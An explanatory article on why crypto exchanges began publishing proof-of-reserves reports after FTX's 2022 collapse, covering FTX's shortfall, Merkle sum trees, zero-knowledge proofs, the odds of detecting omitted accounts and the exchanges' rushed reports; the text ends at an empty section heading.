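# Crypto exchanges' proof-of-reserves disclosures after the FTX collapse

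## What does a crypto exchange owe its customers, and what did FTX's collapse reveal?

A proof of reserves is a published demonstration that a cryptocurrency exchange controls enough of a given coin to cover what it owes its customers in that coin. The exchange, a security firm or an accounting firm may prepare it. The idea dates from 2014, but few exchanges took it up until November 2022, when FTX, then one of the world's largest exchanges, went bankrupt with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. Several rivals published such reports within weeks. Critics objected that the reports left out too much, and accounting firms stopped preparing them, but a number of exchanges carried on. The episode is a well-documented example of a reactive commitment, a voluntary promise that companies make in response to a scandal, accident or failure in their industry. It therefore has some bearing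 on the safety promises AI companies make after a shock.

### How a custodial exchange works

Coins such as bitcoin are entries on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Whoever knows the secret key to an address on that ledger can move the coins there. People can keep their own keys, but many who trade prefer a custodial exchange, a company that takes in their coins or ordinary money and holds the keys itself. The company records each customer's balance in its own database. When two of its customers trade with each other, it can update their balances without moving anything on the blockchain. Saggese, Segalla and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers*, cite research showing that most crypto trading happens inside exchanges in this way.

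A customer whose exchange account shows "2 bitcoins" has a claim on a company, but this claim differs from a bank deposit. A bank lends out deposits openly, a supervisor checks whether it can absorb losses, and deposit insurance repays ordinary savers up to a limit if it fails. Customers of crypto exchanges have usually had neither this supervision nor this insurance, and most did not think they were lending anything. Saggese and colleagues, a team that includes staff of Austria's central bank and its financial regulator, found that the services of Austrian crypto firms were closer to those of brokers, money exchanges and funds than to those of banks. The regulator supervised those firms, but under the Anti-Money Laundering Act, which does little to help customers know whether their coins are still there.

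### Reserves, liabilities and solvency

Customer liabilities are the coins and money an exchange owes its customers, as recorded in its own accounts. Reserves are the coins it controls and can use to pay them. The reserve ratio is the amount of a given coin the exchange holds divided by the amount it owes customers at one moment, and 100% means full backing. Solvency covers the whole company, which is solvent if its total assets are worth at least as much as everything it owes, including to lenders.

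Customers of a hypothetical exchange have deposited 1,000 bitcoins, priced at $20,000 each. The exchange also has $6 million in cash and owes a lender $5 million. The table shows, in millions of dollars, how its books change if it lends 600 of the coins to a sister company, and if that loan then goes bad. The last column shows an exchange that kept all the coins but borrowed more.

| | All coins kept | 600 coins lent out | The loan goes bad | All coins kept, bigger debt |
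|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoins held | 20 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| Loan to sister company | 0 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Cash | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Owed to customers | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Owed to lenders | 5 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Assets minus debts | +1 | +1 | −7 | −6 |
| Reserve ratio | 100% | 40% | 40% | 100% |

Lending out the coins doesn't change the exchange's net worth, because the loan is also an asset. The exchange is still solvent on paper, and it can meet every withdrawal until customers ask for more than 400 bitcoins. After that, further withdrawals depend on how much the sister company can repay. The exchange with the bigger debt still holds all its customers' coins but is insolvent. Whether its customers would get their coins back ahead of the lender depends on the terms they signed and the country's bankruptcy law.

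### The fall of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019, when he already controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm he had started in 2017. Alameda became FTX's largest customer and its main market maker, standing ready to buy and sell so that other traders could always find someone to trade with. Judge Parker (2026) recounts in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, the opinion upholding Bankman-Fried's conviction on appeal, that FTX gave Alameda a substantial line of credit and let its account go below zero. As crypto prices fell, Alameda's net worth shrank from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to around $10 billion in June 2022, and its lenders began to call in loans.

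On November 2, 2022, the news site CoinDesk published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Much of what Alameda owned was FTT, a token that FTX itself issued and whose value depended on confidence in FTX. Customers started to withdraw. On November 6, Changpeng Zhao, then head of Binance, the largest exchange, announced that Binance would sell its FTT. Withdrawals turned into a run, FTT collapsed, and so did the value of Alameda's assets. FTX stopped paying out on November 8. Binance provisionally agreed to buy the company that day and backed out the next. On November 11, FTX filed for bankruptcy, and John J. Ray III, a specialist in failed companies, replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive. Within a week, Axios' *Bankrupt FTX’s new chief describes “unprecedented” failure of corporate controls* (2022) quoted Ray as saying he had never in his career seen "such a complete failure of corporate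 controls".

By March 2023, after months of counting, Ray's team had located about $2.2 billion in wallets linked to FTX.com, the main international exchange, according to The Block's *FTX stakeholder report shows 'massive shortfall' of assets*. Only $694 million of that was easy to sell: cash, bitcoin, ether and stablecoins, which are coins meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Customers' balances came to $11.2 billion, Gizmodo Australia reported, which leaves a shortfall of about $9 billion. PYMNTS's *FTX Crypto Bankruptcy Filing Shows $8.6 Billion Shortfall* gives a figure of $8.69 billion, and subtracting the $385 million that some customers owed the exchange accounts for most of the difference. Alameda had borrowed a net $9.3 billion from FTX.com, more than the entire shortfall.

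The shortfall was worse for bitcoin alone. The Irish Times (2024) reported that Ray told the sentencing court he had found 105 bitcoins on FTX.com, where customers had claims to nearly 100,000. That is a reserve ratio of roughly 0.1%.

At the trial, Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had written "special privileges" into the exchange's code that let Alameda withdraw without limit. Alameda's formal credit line was $65 billion. Some customers who thought they were paying dollars into FTX were paying them into Alameda's bank account. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried directed her to repay Alameda's lenders with FTX customers' funds. Other customer money, Parker wrote, went into investments, political contributions and real estate. The Block reported that Ray's investigators found FTX had mixed customers'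 deposits with company funds from the start. The coins were kept in pooled wallets, so nobody could check customers' holdings separately.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors said he stole over $8 billion from customers. The appeals court upheld the verdict in June 2026, and in September he petitioned the Supreme Court.

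Bankman-Fried still maintains that FTX was solvent and merely short of cash. White, who writes a newsletter on the crypto industry, reproduces a 2025 post from Bankman-Fried's account that defines solvency as "more assets than liabilities", and remarks that the definition is his own, though it is close to the ordinary one. The weak point in his claim is the valuation of the assets. During the run on FTX he posted, "FTX is fine. Assets are fine." At trial he explained that Alameda was then worth about $10 billion more than it owed, and said he deleted the message after learning that the figure had fallen to just above zero. A surplus that can vanish in a market crash, just when customers want their money, gives them little protection. Customers who read the message surely took it to mean that FTX held their coins. Wang testified that FTX did not have enough to cover withdrawals.

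By the time FTX (2026) announced a fifth distribution, of about $900 million, customers with approved claims were due a cumulative 105% of what they had lost, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). Those losses were valued in dollars as of November 11, 2022, near the bottom of the market, so someone who had held a bitcoin was paid its price on that day and missed the rise that followed. Part of the money came from lucky investments, including a stake in the AI company Anthropic. The appeals court considered all this irrelevant, because taking customers' money under false pretences is fraud even if the taker intends to return it and the investments do well.

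### Why customers elsewhere could not tell

In November 2022, customers of other exchanges had almost no way to check whether their coins were still there. An exchange's reassurances were worthless as evidence, because FTX had given the same ones an honest exchange would give. Bankman-Fried had repeatedly told the public that FTX held customer deposits in custody, kept them separate from company assets and did not use them, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*. A successful withdrawal did not prove much either. In the invented example above, the exchange that had lent out 600 of its 1,000 coins would have paid withdrawals every day until the run.

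Blockchains are public, but they don't show customers whether an exchange holds enough to cover what it owes. The ledger shows addresses without owners' names, and a single exchange may use a great many of them. What the exchange owes appears only in its private database. Even researchers with a regulator's data, who had far more to work with than customers did, struggled to verify firms' holdings. Saggese and colleagues traced the Bitcoin and Ethereum holdings of four Austrian firms and compared them with the firms' filed balance sheets. The numbers were consistent for two of the four. The other mismatches do not necessarily mean that coins were missing, because the researchers lacked complete lists of the firms' addresses and the balance sheets did not break holdings down by coin.

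Published accounts were scarce as well. Coinbase had to publish audited accounts because it had listed on Nasdaq in 2021, but most of its large rivals were private companies. Professionals who could demand documents did not necessarily fare better. Ellison testified that, on Bankman-Fried's instructions, she sent one of Alameda's lenders a false balance sheet to make Alameda look richer than it was.

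### What an accountant's report is worth

The usual remedy is to have an outsider check the books. Accountants sell several kinds of check, some much stronger than others, but after FTX many people called them all "audits".

A financial statement audit examines a company's full accounts, debts as well as assets, under professional standards. It ends with an opinion on whether those accounts fairly present the company's position. For companies listed in the United States, the auditor must be independent of the client and answers to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can discipline them. In *Investors in the Crypto Asset Markets Should Exercise Caution*, staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator, tell investors that they can recognise such an audit from the auditor's report, which clearly states whether the work followed PCAOB standards.

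An assurance engagement can be much narrower than an audit. An audit is technically one kind of assurance, but in this trade "assurance" tends to mean something smaller. The company makes a particular claim, such as that it held at least as many bitcoins as it owed customers at midnight on a given date, and the accountant tests that claim and reaches a conclusion. With "reasonable" assurance, the accountant does enough work to state that the claim is right. "Limited" assurance involves less work and a weaker conclusion, roughly that the accountant found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong.

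In agreed-upon procedures, the accountant performs steps chosen with the client and reports the findings of each step, but gives no conclusion. For example, an exchange might provide a list of ten addresses and ask for the total, and the accountant would report that they held 1,000 bitcoins. The report would not cover whether the exchange owed customers 1,000 or 2,500. In the PCAOB's *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023), staff of the board's investor advocate stressed that the client's management decides on the procedures and that the accountant does not vouch that they are sufficient. They added that the board's standards and inspections do not cover any proof-of-reserves work, even work that offers reasonable assurance.

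A full audit is by far the best of these, but it is not a guarantee. The accounting firm Armanino audited FTX US, the group's American exchange, and Ray's team reported a shortfall there too.

### Mt. Gox and the years of little interest

A similar collapse had happened in 2014. Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that had once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, halted withdrawals that February and filed for bankruptcy protection by the end of the month. About 850,000 bitcoins were missing, including about 750,000 that belonged to customers, although the company later found around 200,000 in an old wallet. The American exchange Kraken carried out its first proof of reserves in March 2014, according to Blockworks' *Are Exchanges Falling Short on Proof of Reserves Efforts?*. The method appealed to people because customers could use cryptography to do part of the checking themselves instead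 of relying entirely on an accountant.

Few exchanges followed, probably because none was losing customers for lack of a report, and publishing one meant taking on work and scrutiny that competitors avoided. A lack of tools does not seem to be the reason, since Saggese and colleagues point to two research teams that had built software by 2015 to automate such checks on Bitcoin exchanges. Kraken resumed the practice in February 2022 with a report by Armanino that covered bitcoin and ether. A second report in August, three months before FTX failed, added five more coins.

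## How does a proof of reserves work?

Most later proof-of-reserves reports follow the same plan as Kraken's 2014 report. The exchange picks a single moment, called the snapshot, and tries to prove how many coins it controlled then (the proof of assets) and how many it owed its customers (the proof of liabilities). Neither proof is much use without the other, but in late 2022 Thomas Perfumo, Kraken's head of strategy, told Blockworks that reports without a proof of liabilities were common.

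Most of the cryptography deals with liabilities, because outsiders can't see the exchange's database and an exchange that is short of coins has a strong incentive to understate what it owes.

### Showing control of the coins

Only someone who controls coins can move them, so the crudest way for an exchange to prove its reserves is to move them. In 2011, when customers doubted Mt. Gox, it sent 424,242 bitcoins to an address it had announced in advance. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, recounts this in *Having a safe CEX* (2022), an essay on how centralized exchanges (CEXs) could prove they are solvent. Mt. Gox never repeated the transfer. It had exposed the size of the exchange's business and the addresses it used, as Dagher, Bünz and colleagues (2015) point out in *Provisions*, a paper that proposed a more private method.

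An exchange can also prove that it controls an address by signing a message, which doesn't require moving any coins. The exchange publishes a list of its addresses and uses the secret key of each one to sign a short text. Anyone can check the signature against the address, and only someone with the key could have made it. Readers then look up what each address held at the snapshot and add up the balances. On OKX's *Proof of Reserves* page, the signed text is "I am an OKX address". A signature on a fixed sentence like this shows only that OKX had the key at some point. If the text included a code from the latest block of transactions, which nobody could have known earlier, the signature would also have to be recent.

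The lists can be long, and OKX (2024) published more than 680,000 addresses with its report that May. Exchanges also keep most of their coins in "cold storage", with the keys on offline computers, so every signature takes effort and carries some risk. Buterin suggests that an exchange could reuse a few long-lived addresses and prove control of each one once, or keep many addresses and prove control of a random sample each time. *A ZK-SNARK based Proof of Assets Protocol for Bitcoin Exchanges* (Reddy, 2022) describes another method, in which the exchange signs a transaction that would spend all its coins but adds one invalid input so that the network would reject it. This proves that the exchange could spend the coins, but it reveals every address.

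None of these methods works for ordinary money, so customers have to trust a bank or an auditor to confirm a dollar balance. Even for coins, a signature proves that the exchange controls a key, but not that it owns the coins or that nobody else has a claim on them.

### Adding up what customers are owed

The simplest proof of liabilities would be a public list of every customer's name and balance. Each customer could find their own line, and anyone could add up the total. Few customers would accept having their names and balances published. Replacing the names with codes would help, but the balances would still be public, and a series of reports would show how each one changed.

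Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, proposed a more private method in 2013, according to Princeton CITP's blog post about the *Provisions* paper. Interest grew when Mt. Gox failed, CoinDesk reported in *How To Prove That Exchanges Really Have Your Money* in February 2014. That month, Zak Wilcox published a write-up of Maxwell's idea that later researchers cite as its standard description.

The method relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short code. The same data always produce the same code, and any change to the data produces a different one. Nobody can feasibly recover the data from the code or find two sets of data with the same code. A Merkle tree hashes pieces of data, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until a single code, the root, remains. A Merkle sum tree also adds up balances at each step.

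Suppose an exchange owes a total of 1,000 bitcoins to four customers. It makes a "leaf" for each customer, consisting of the customer's balance and a hash. The exchange computes the hash from the customer's user ID, the balance and a random number that it gives only to that customer. Without the random number, someone who knew a customer's ID could try one balance after another until the hash matched.

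| Node | Bitcoins | What its hash covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's leaf | 120 | Ana's ID, balance and random number |
| Ben's leaf | 310 | Ben's ID, balance and random number |
| Chloe's leaf | 250 | Chloe's ID, balance and random number |
| Dev's leaf | 320 | Dev's ID, balance and random number |
| Parent of Ana and Ben | 430 | Both leaves, including their balances |
| Parent of Chloe and Dev | 570 | Both leaves, including their balances |
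| Root | 1,000 | Both parents, including their balances |

The exchange publishes the root, which consists of the total and one hash. When Ben wants to check, he receives his random number and two nodes: Ana's leaf, without her name, and the parent of Chloe and Dev. His software then does the following:

1. It hashes his ID, his balance of 310 and his random number to make his leaf.
2. It adds Ana's 120 to get 430, and hashes the two leaves together to make their parent.
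3. It adds 570 to get 1,000, and hashes the two parents together to make the root.
4. It compares the result with the published root, and checks that neither of the balances he received is negative.

If the exchange had recorded 31 bitcoins for Ben instead of 310, his leaf would have a different hash, and so would every node above it. The exchange couldn't hide the change by sending him doctored nodes, because it would need to find different data that produced the same root.

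Ben needs very little data even if the exchange has many customers. Each doubling of the number of customers adds one node to the data he receives, so a million customers require about 20 nodes. *SNARKed Merkle Sum Tree*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, assumes that large exchanges have around 2^28 accounts, or 268 million, which would require 28 nodes.

Everyone must see the same root, or the exchange could build a separate tree for each customer who checks. Each leaf must also include something unique to the customer. Otherwise, if two customers each held 310 bitcoins, the exchange could show both of them the same leaf and count the coins only once. Dagher and colleagues call this a clash attack.

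A parent's hash must also cover each child's balance separately. In Maxwell's design, as Dagher and colleagues describe it, the hash covers only the combined balance and the children's hashes. The exchange could then give the parent of Ana and Ben a balance of 310 bitcoins instead of 430. It would tell Ana that the leaf next to hers holds 190 bitcoins, and tell Ben that the leaf next to his holds none. Both customers would calculate a sum of 310 and get the right root, and the exchange would have hidden 120 bitcoins of debt. Buterin describes a version in which the hash covers both children's balances, which prevents this.

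*Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges* (Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji, 2022) reports that several high-profile exchanges made mistakes of this kind in their proofs of liabilities, which defeated the proofs' purpose. One mistake was shortening hashes to 8 bytes, so that a determined cheat could find two accounts with the same hash.

### Hidden negative balances

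An exchange that is short of coins could also invent a customer who owes it money. Suppose it has lent out 400 of its 1,000 bitcoins. It creates a fake account with a balance of −400 and pairs it with Dev's leaf, which gives their parent a balance of −80. It pairs that parent with Chloe's 250 to get 170, then adds Ana and Ben's combined 430 to get a root of 600. The exchange now appears to owe only the 600 bitcoins it still has.

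Dev's proof would include the balance of −400, and Chloe's would include the −80. Either customer would reject the proof, because no real customer's balance should be below zero. Ana and Ben would see only positive numbers and accept the false total, so the fraud works only if neither Chloe nor Dev checks. Buterin, who gives a similar example, notes that the fake account gains the exchange nothing. If the exchange knows that Chloe and Dev won't check, it can leave them out of the tree, which would hide 570 bitcoins instead of 400.

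That reassurance depends on customers seeing the sums. A plain Merkle tree contains hashes but no running totals, so Dev could not detect the fake account next to his. Only someone who went through the whole list of balances could find it. Perfumo told Blockworks that excluding negative balances is one of the keys to a sound proof.

Negative balances can also be genuine, because many exchanges lend to traders. FTX let Alameda's account go far below zero. If FTX had published a total of customer balances that subtracted Alameda's debt, the total could have been billions of dollars too low. Banning all negative balances is too strict for an exchange that offers loans, so Buterin proposes letting an account go below zero in one coin if it has enough collateral in others. The exchange would prove cryptographically that every account obeyed this rule, which would prevent secret exemptions like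 Alameda's.

### Proving it without showing the numbers

In the example, Ben learned that another customer holds exactly 120 bitcoins. Someone with many accounts could learn much more. Competitors can also see how large the exchange is from the published total, and they could use regular reports to track how fast it is growing or shrinking.

Kraken avoided some of this in 2014 by keeping its total secret. Its outside auditor, Stefan Thomas, checked the sums privately and vouched that assets exceeded liabilities, according to CoinDesk's *What Really Happens Inside a Bitcoin Audit*. Kraken published the root hash and gave each customer their own branch of the tree, so customers could confirm that their balance was included, but they had to trust Thomas on the total.

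Zero-knowledge proofs remove much of the need for that trust. They let someone prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. *Provisions* used them to hide balances, totals and the exchange's addresses.

The exchange first publishes a "commitment" to each balance, which is a number that hides the balance but prevents the exchange from changing it later. Provisions uses Pedersen commitments, which have the form g^m × h^r. Here m is the balance, r is a random number, and g and h are fixed public values. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their balances. For Ana and Ben, with random numbers r and s:

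(g^120 × h^r) × (g^310 × h^s) = g^430 × h^(r+s)

Anyone can therefore multiply all the commitments together to get a commitment to the total owed, without learning a single balance. Ben privately receives his own random number, which lets him check that his commitment contains 310.

Ben can no longer see the numbers near his, so he can't spot a negative balance. The arithmetic also wraps around at a number q, which is close to 2^256, so −400 becomes q − 400, a huge positive number that still subtracts 400 when added to the total. Provisions prevents this with a range proof. The exchange commits separately to each binary digit of a balance, up to 51 digits, and proves that each one is 0 or 1. Fifty-one digits are enough to represent all the bitcoins that will ever exist, in units of a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin, but far too few for q − 400.

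To prove its assets, the exchange picks a large set of blockchain addresses, some its own and some other people's. For each address, it publishes a commitment to either the address's balance or zero. It then proves that it knows the secret key for every address whose balance it counted, without revealing which addresses those are. Multiplying the commitments gives a commitment to the exchange's total assets. Finally, the exchange proves that its assets minus its liabilities equal zero or, in a variant, some positive surplus.

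Dagher and colleagues tested the method with 2 million customers, about as many as Coinbase claimed in 2015. A single server generated the proof in a few hours, and the proof took up less than 20 gigabytes. A customer could run their own check in under a hundredth of a second. The proof of assets worked only with addresses that had a public key already visible on the blockchain and didn't need several keys. Only about 431,000 of the 1.3 million addresses with more than 0.01 bitcoin were candidates.

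Hiding the addresses also makes it easier for two exchanges to count the same coins. Provisions offers an optional defence, in which each exchange publishes a code for every address it counts, calculated from that address's secret key. The code doesn't reveal the address, but the same key always gives the same code, so if two exchanges counted the same address, their codes would match. The exchanges would have to run their proofs at the same moment, because otherwise they could move the coins to a new address between proofs.

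By the time FTX failed, general-purpose proof systems had made many of these specially designed methods unnecessary. CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin, Coinbase, Kraken, Binance promote trustless CEXs* reports that Buterin published his essay on November 19, 2022, eight days after the bankruptcy, with contributions from Binance, Coinbase and Kraken. He proposed using a zk-SNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that works for almost any calculation. The exchange would prove that the balances in its tree add up to the claimed total and that none is negative. Ben would still receive a path to the root, but it would no longer include Ana's balance.

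Many zk-SNARKs require someone to generate public settings from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers might be able to forge proofs. Developers therefore often hold a ceremony with many participants, which is safe if at least one of them destroys their share. zk-STARKs need no such secret, as Lavin, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, although their proofs tend to be larger. OKX said in a review of its first year that it started with an ordinary Merkle tree in November 2022 and added zk-STARKs in April 2023. In 2024 it cut its proof file from 2.55 gigabytes to 598 kilobytes, according to its *Our 24th Monthly Proof of Reserves Showcases USD 20.3 Billion*. Binance also uses zero-knowledge proofs and published one for ten coins in November 2026, according to Basis Desk's *Binance Releases ZK Reserve Proof After Hack*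 (2026).

| Design | What it proves | What others can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Public list of balances | The total owed | Every balance |
| Maxwell's Merkle sum tree | The total owed, if enough customers check | The total, the exchange's addresses and, for each customer, a few nearby balances or sums |
| Provisions | Assets cover liabilities, and no balance is negative | A large set of addresses that includes the exchange's own |
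| zk-SNARK or zk-STARK proof of liabilities | The balances in the tree add up to the stated total, and none is negative | The total, and usually the exchange's addresses |

In all these designs, an exchange can leave out a customer such as Ben and still produce a valid proof about everyone else. For that reason *PoRv2* (2025), a system from the blockchain security firm OtterSec, combines zero-knowledge proofs with a Merkle tree in which customers can look for their own balance.

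### The chance of catching an omission

Customers outside the tree are the only people who can tell that they are missing, so the method depends on how many of them check. Suppose an exchange omits k accounts and each owner checks with probability p. One owner fails to check with probability 1 − p. If the owners decide independently, all k fail to check with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them discovers the omission is therefore

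1 − (1 − p)^k

*LPOR* (Kim, Bator and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to an exchange with 10 million customers that omits 100 of them. The chance of detection is 0.995% if 0.01% of customers check, and 9.52% if 0.1% check. The table extends the calculation to larger omissions and a higher rate of checking.

| Share of customers who check | 100 omitted | 1,000 omitted | 10,000 omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
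| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The chance of being caught depends heavily on how many accounts the exchange omits, not on how much those accounts hold. To hide a gap of $8.7 billion, about the size of FTX's, by leaving out accounts worth $10,000 each, an exchange would have to omit 870,000 customers. Even if only 0.01% of them checked, that would be 87 people. An exchange that left out its 100 largest customers could hide far more money than one that left out 100 small ones, at the same risk, if the large customers were no more likely to check. Dagher and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that large customers would be more likely to check, because they have more to lose.

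Kim and colleagues assumed the rates of 0.01% and 0.1% rather than measuring them, arguing that few people will run a cryptographic script. They propose LPOR, which makes checking easier by splitting balances into standard amounts in a public table. A customer with 3.12 bitcoins would have three entries of 1, one of 0.1 and two of 0.01, each with its own code. Customers look for their codes, and anyone can add up the table, which has no negative entries. Technically skilled outsiders check that the table matches the published root. Kim and colleagues suppose that 0.5% to 5% of customers would take part, which would raise the chance of catching at least one of 100 omissions to between 39% and 99%. They didn't test LPOR with real customers, so these higher rates are also assumptions.

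OKX has published some figures on participation, but they are hard to interpret. OKX (2023) announced in February 2023 that over 90,000 users had verified that its proof included their balances, but the announcement's summary says only that they had "viewed" the proof of liabilities. Later that year, *Our Proof of Reserves 13 Months On*, by OKX executives Rafique and Lau, counted more than a million people who had looked at the data or verified their balances, without separating the two groups. By May 2024, OKX put the number who had "viewed and verified" at 1.5 million, out of more than 50 million users. In 2025, OKX's *Three Years of Proof of Reserves* reported that use of its zero-knowledge check had risen 386% in a year, but gave no absolute number.

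Taken at face value, 1.5 million out of 50 million is 3%, well above the rates that Kim and colleagues assume for ordinary Merkle proofs, but p is the chance that a customer checks one particular report, and OKX had published 19 by then. If each of those people checked once, an average of about 79,000 people checked each report, or 0.16% of users. At that rate, the chance of catching 100 omissions in a single report is about 15%. The true rate could be higher, because some people check repeatedly and many of the 50 million may have no coins on the exchange. It could also be much lower if most of those counted only looked at the page. A rate of 0.1% is therefore a plausible guess, but OKX's numbers aren't enough to confirm it.

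Regular reports make omissions easier to detect. If an exchange omitted the same 100 customers from 19 reports in a row, and a fresh random 0.16% of customers checked each one, the chance of detection would reach about 95%.

However, the customers who check are not a random sample, and the exchange may know who they are. People usually start the check on the exchange's own website, which can record every visit. The exchange can then omit customers who have never shown interest in checking. *Statistical Attacks on Proof of Solvency* (2022), by Jump Crypto, a trading firm's crypto arm, modelled this for an exchange where 1% of customers check. If the exchange can't predict who they are and a single failed check exposes it, it can take the deposits of about 10 customers and still have a 90% chance of not being caught. If it can predict them almost perfectly, the number rises to 1,054. If it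 can also dismiss complaints until there are 50, the number rises to 411,795. The paper doesn't claim that these settings are realistic, but the results show how much the simple formula depends on random checking.

An exchange may well be able to dismiss complaints, because balances change constantly and customers who forget about a recent trade will think the snapshot is wrong. Ben also can't prove that he was left out. He places orders by logging in with a password, not by signing them with a key, so he has no cryptographic record of what the exchange owes him. Customers who dislike the exchange can also falsely claim that their check failed, and the exchange can't prove them wrong. Dagher and colleagues think cryptography cannot settle such disputes and expect that legal regulation will be needed.

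Jump Crypto suggests sending every customer their proof automatically, so that the exchange learns much less about who checks. This would probably also lead to more mistaken complaints. It also suggests that auditors or regulators open accounts while posing as ordinary customers. They would keep careful records of their balances, so one or two failed checks would be enough for them to start an investigation.

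## Why did rival exchanges adopt it within weeks, and did it calm customers?

On November 8, 2022, the day FTX stopped paying out, Changpeng Zhao of Binance wrote on Twitter, "All crypto exchanges should do merkle-tree proof-of-reserves" (reproduced by ForkLog). He added that banks run on fractional reserves but crypto exchanges should not, and that Binance would start publishing proofs soon. Within a day, eight more exchanges had made the same promise: Gate.io, KuCoin, Poloniex, Bitget, Huobi, OKX, Deribit and Bybit. According to CoinDesk's *Crypto Exchanges Scramble to Compile 'Proof of Reserves'* (2022), all nine said they would publish within the next month.

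### From promises to reports

Binance started with the easiest part, listing some of its assets. Its *Our Commitment To Transparency* (2022), dated November 10, listed wallets holding about 475,000 bitcoins, 4.8 million ether, $40 billion in stablecoins and 58 million BNB, Binance's own token. The list covered six of the roughly 600 coins on its platform, according to Finance Magnates' *Crypto.com Releases Cold Wallet Addresses of Select ‘Largest Assets’*. Binance called the list incomplete and a starting point, and gave no figure for what it owed customers.

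Other exchanges did much the same over the next few days, sometimes in response to a rumour. Kitco's *Crypto exchanges release “Proof of Reserves” to help calm anxious investors* (2022) reported that KuCoin posted an overview of its wallets after talk spread that it had a lot of money in FTX. Crypto.com and OKX opened public dashboards of their holdings on November 11 and 12, using the blockchain data firm Nansen. On November 12, Huobi published a list of wallets holding an estimated $3.5 billion and said an audited report would follow. The next day its parent company disclosed that it had $18.1 million stuck at FTX, including $13.2 million of customers' assets, according to Axios' *Crypto exchanges volunteer partial audits in trust exercise* (2022).

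The first new proofs that included liabilities came in late November. OKX launched a page where customers could check bitcoin, ether and the stablecoin tether. On November 25, Binance released a Merkle proof for bitcoin alone. Binance (2022) stated that three days earlier it had held 582,486 bitcoins and owed customers 575,742, a reserve ratio of 101%.

Jesse Powell, Kraken's chief executive, attacked Binance's proof the next day. In tweets quoted by Forkast, he called a statement of assets "pointless without liabilities" and argued that without an auditor nobody could rule out negative balances in the tree. Zhao replied that Binance had not counted accounts with negative balances. That is hard to reconcile with Binance's announcement, in which the exchange said some customers would have negative balances in a coin because it offers loans. Binance planned to add the kind of collateral proof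 Buterin had proposed.

Exchanges released accountants' reports in December, most of them by one firm, Mazars. BingX (2022) announced the first on December 1, with reserve ratios between 112% and 186% for four coins. Binance's followed on December 7 and Crypto.com's two days later, as CoinDesk's *Crypto.com Releases Proof-of-Reserves Data Showing Client Assets Are Fully Backed* (2022) reported. On December 16, news broke that Mazars had paused this work for all its crypto clients. OKX, which did not use an accountant, published its second report a week later. It showed that OKX held 113,754 bitcoins and owed 112,192. The Block's *OKX publishes second proof-of-reserves report* (2022) reported that OKX had committed to publishing a new report every month.

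The table lists what exchanges promised beside what they delivered. It draws partly on a list kept by Nic Carter, a partner at the investment firm Castle Island Ventures, who had campaigned for proofs of reserves for years. Carter's *Proof of Reserves* page graded and dated each exchange's effort. A dash means no date is known.

| Exchange | Promise | Wallet list or dashboard | Proof that included liabilities |
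|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | Nov 8 | Nov 10 | Merkle proof for bitcoin, Nov 25; Mazars report, Dec 7 |
| OKX | Nov 9 | Nov 12 | Merkle proof for three coins, late Nov; second report, late Dec |
| KuCoin | Nov 9 | By Nov 11 | Mazars report, announced Dec 5 |
| Bybit | Nov 9 | By Nov 30 | Merkle proof for four coins, Dec |
| Bitget | Nov 9 | – | Merkle proof, Dec 5 |
| Deribit | Nov 9 | By Nov 30 | Merkle proof, by Jan 2023 |
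| Gate.io | Nov 9 | – | Armanino report on October balances |
| Huobi | Nov 9 | Nov 12 | Not on Carter's list |
| Poloniex | Nov 9 | – | Not on Carter's list |
| MEXC Global | By Nov 14 | – | Not on Carter's list |
| Crypto.com | By Nov 14, to undergo an audit | Nov 11 | Mazars report, Dec 9 |
| BingX | – | – | Mazars report, Dec 1 |

Seven of the nine exchanges that made promises within about a day appear on Carter's list with a proof that customers could check. That is a fairly good record for promises made in a panic, although Gate.io's report used balances from before the panic began. The other two, Huobi and Poloniex, may have published something that Carter missed, since the list also omits BingX.

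### The fear of a run

After FTX halted withdrawals, customers of every other exchange could see that theirs might be next. A run threatened even an exchange that still held all its customers' coins, because it would lose the trading fees it depended on.

*Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026), a study of Austrian firms, found a broad rise in withdrawals by retail-like customers around FTX's collapse, while institutions made large deposits. Galati et al. (2024) found that the trouble spread across exchanges and that investors moved from riskier coins into better-established ones. Bloomberg (2022) reported that from October 30 to November 5, before CoinDesk's story about Alameda had fully played out, Binance still took in over $590 million more in Ethereum-based tokens than it paid out.

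Fear of a run fits the timing best. Rival exchanges promised proof of reserves within about a day of FTX halting withdrawals, after eight years in which few exchanges had shown any interest. Lennix Lai, an OKX executive, told Axios that the company was doing "whatever we can to demonstrate our solvency and stability". But fear alone doesn't explain why so many exchanges chose the same obscure cryptographic method instead of promising full audits, insurance, or separate legal custody for customers' coins.

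### Following Binance

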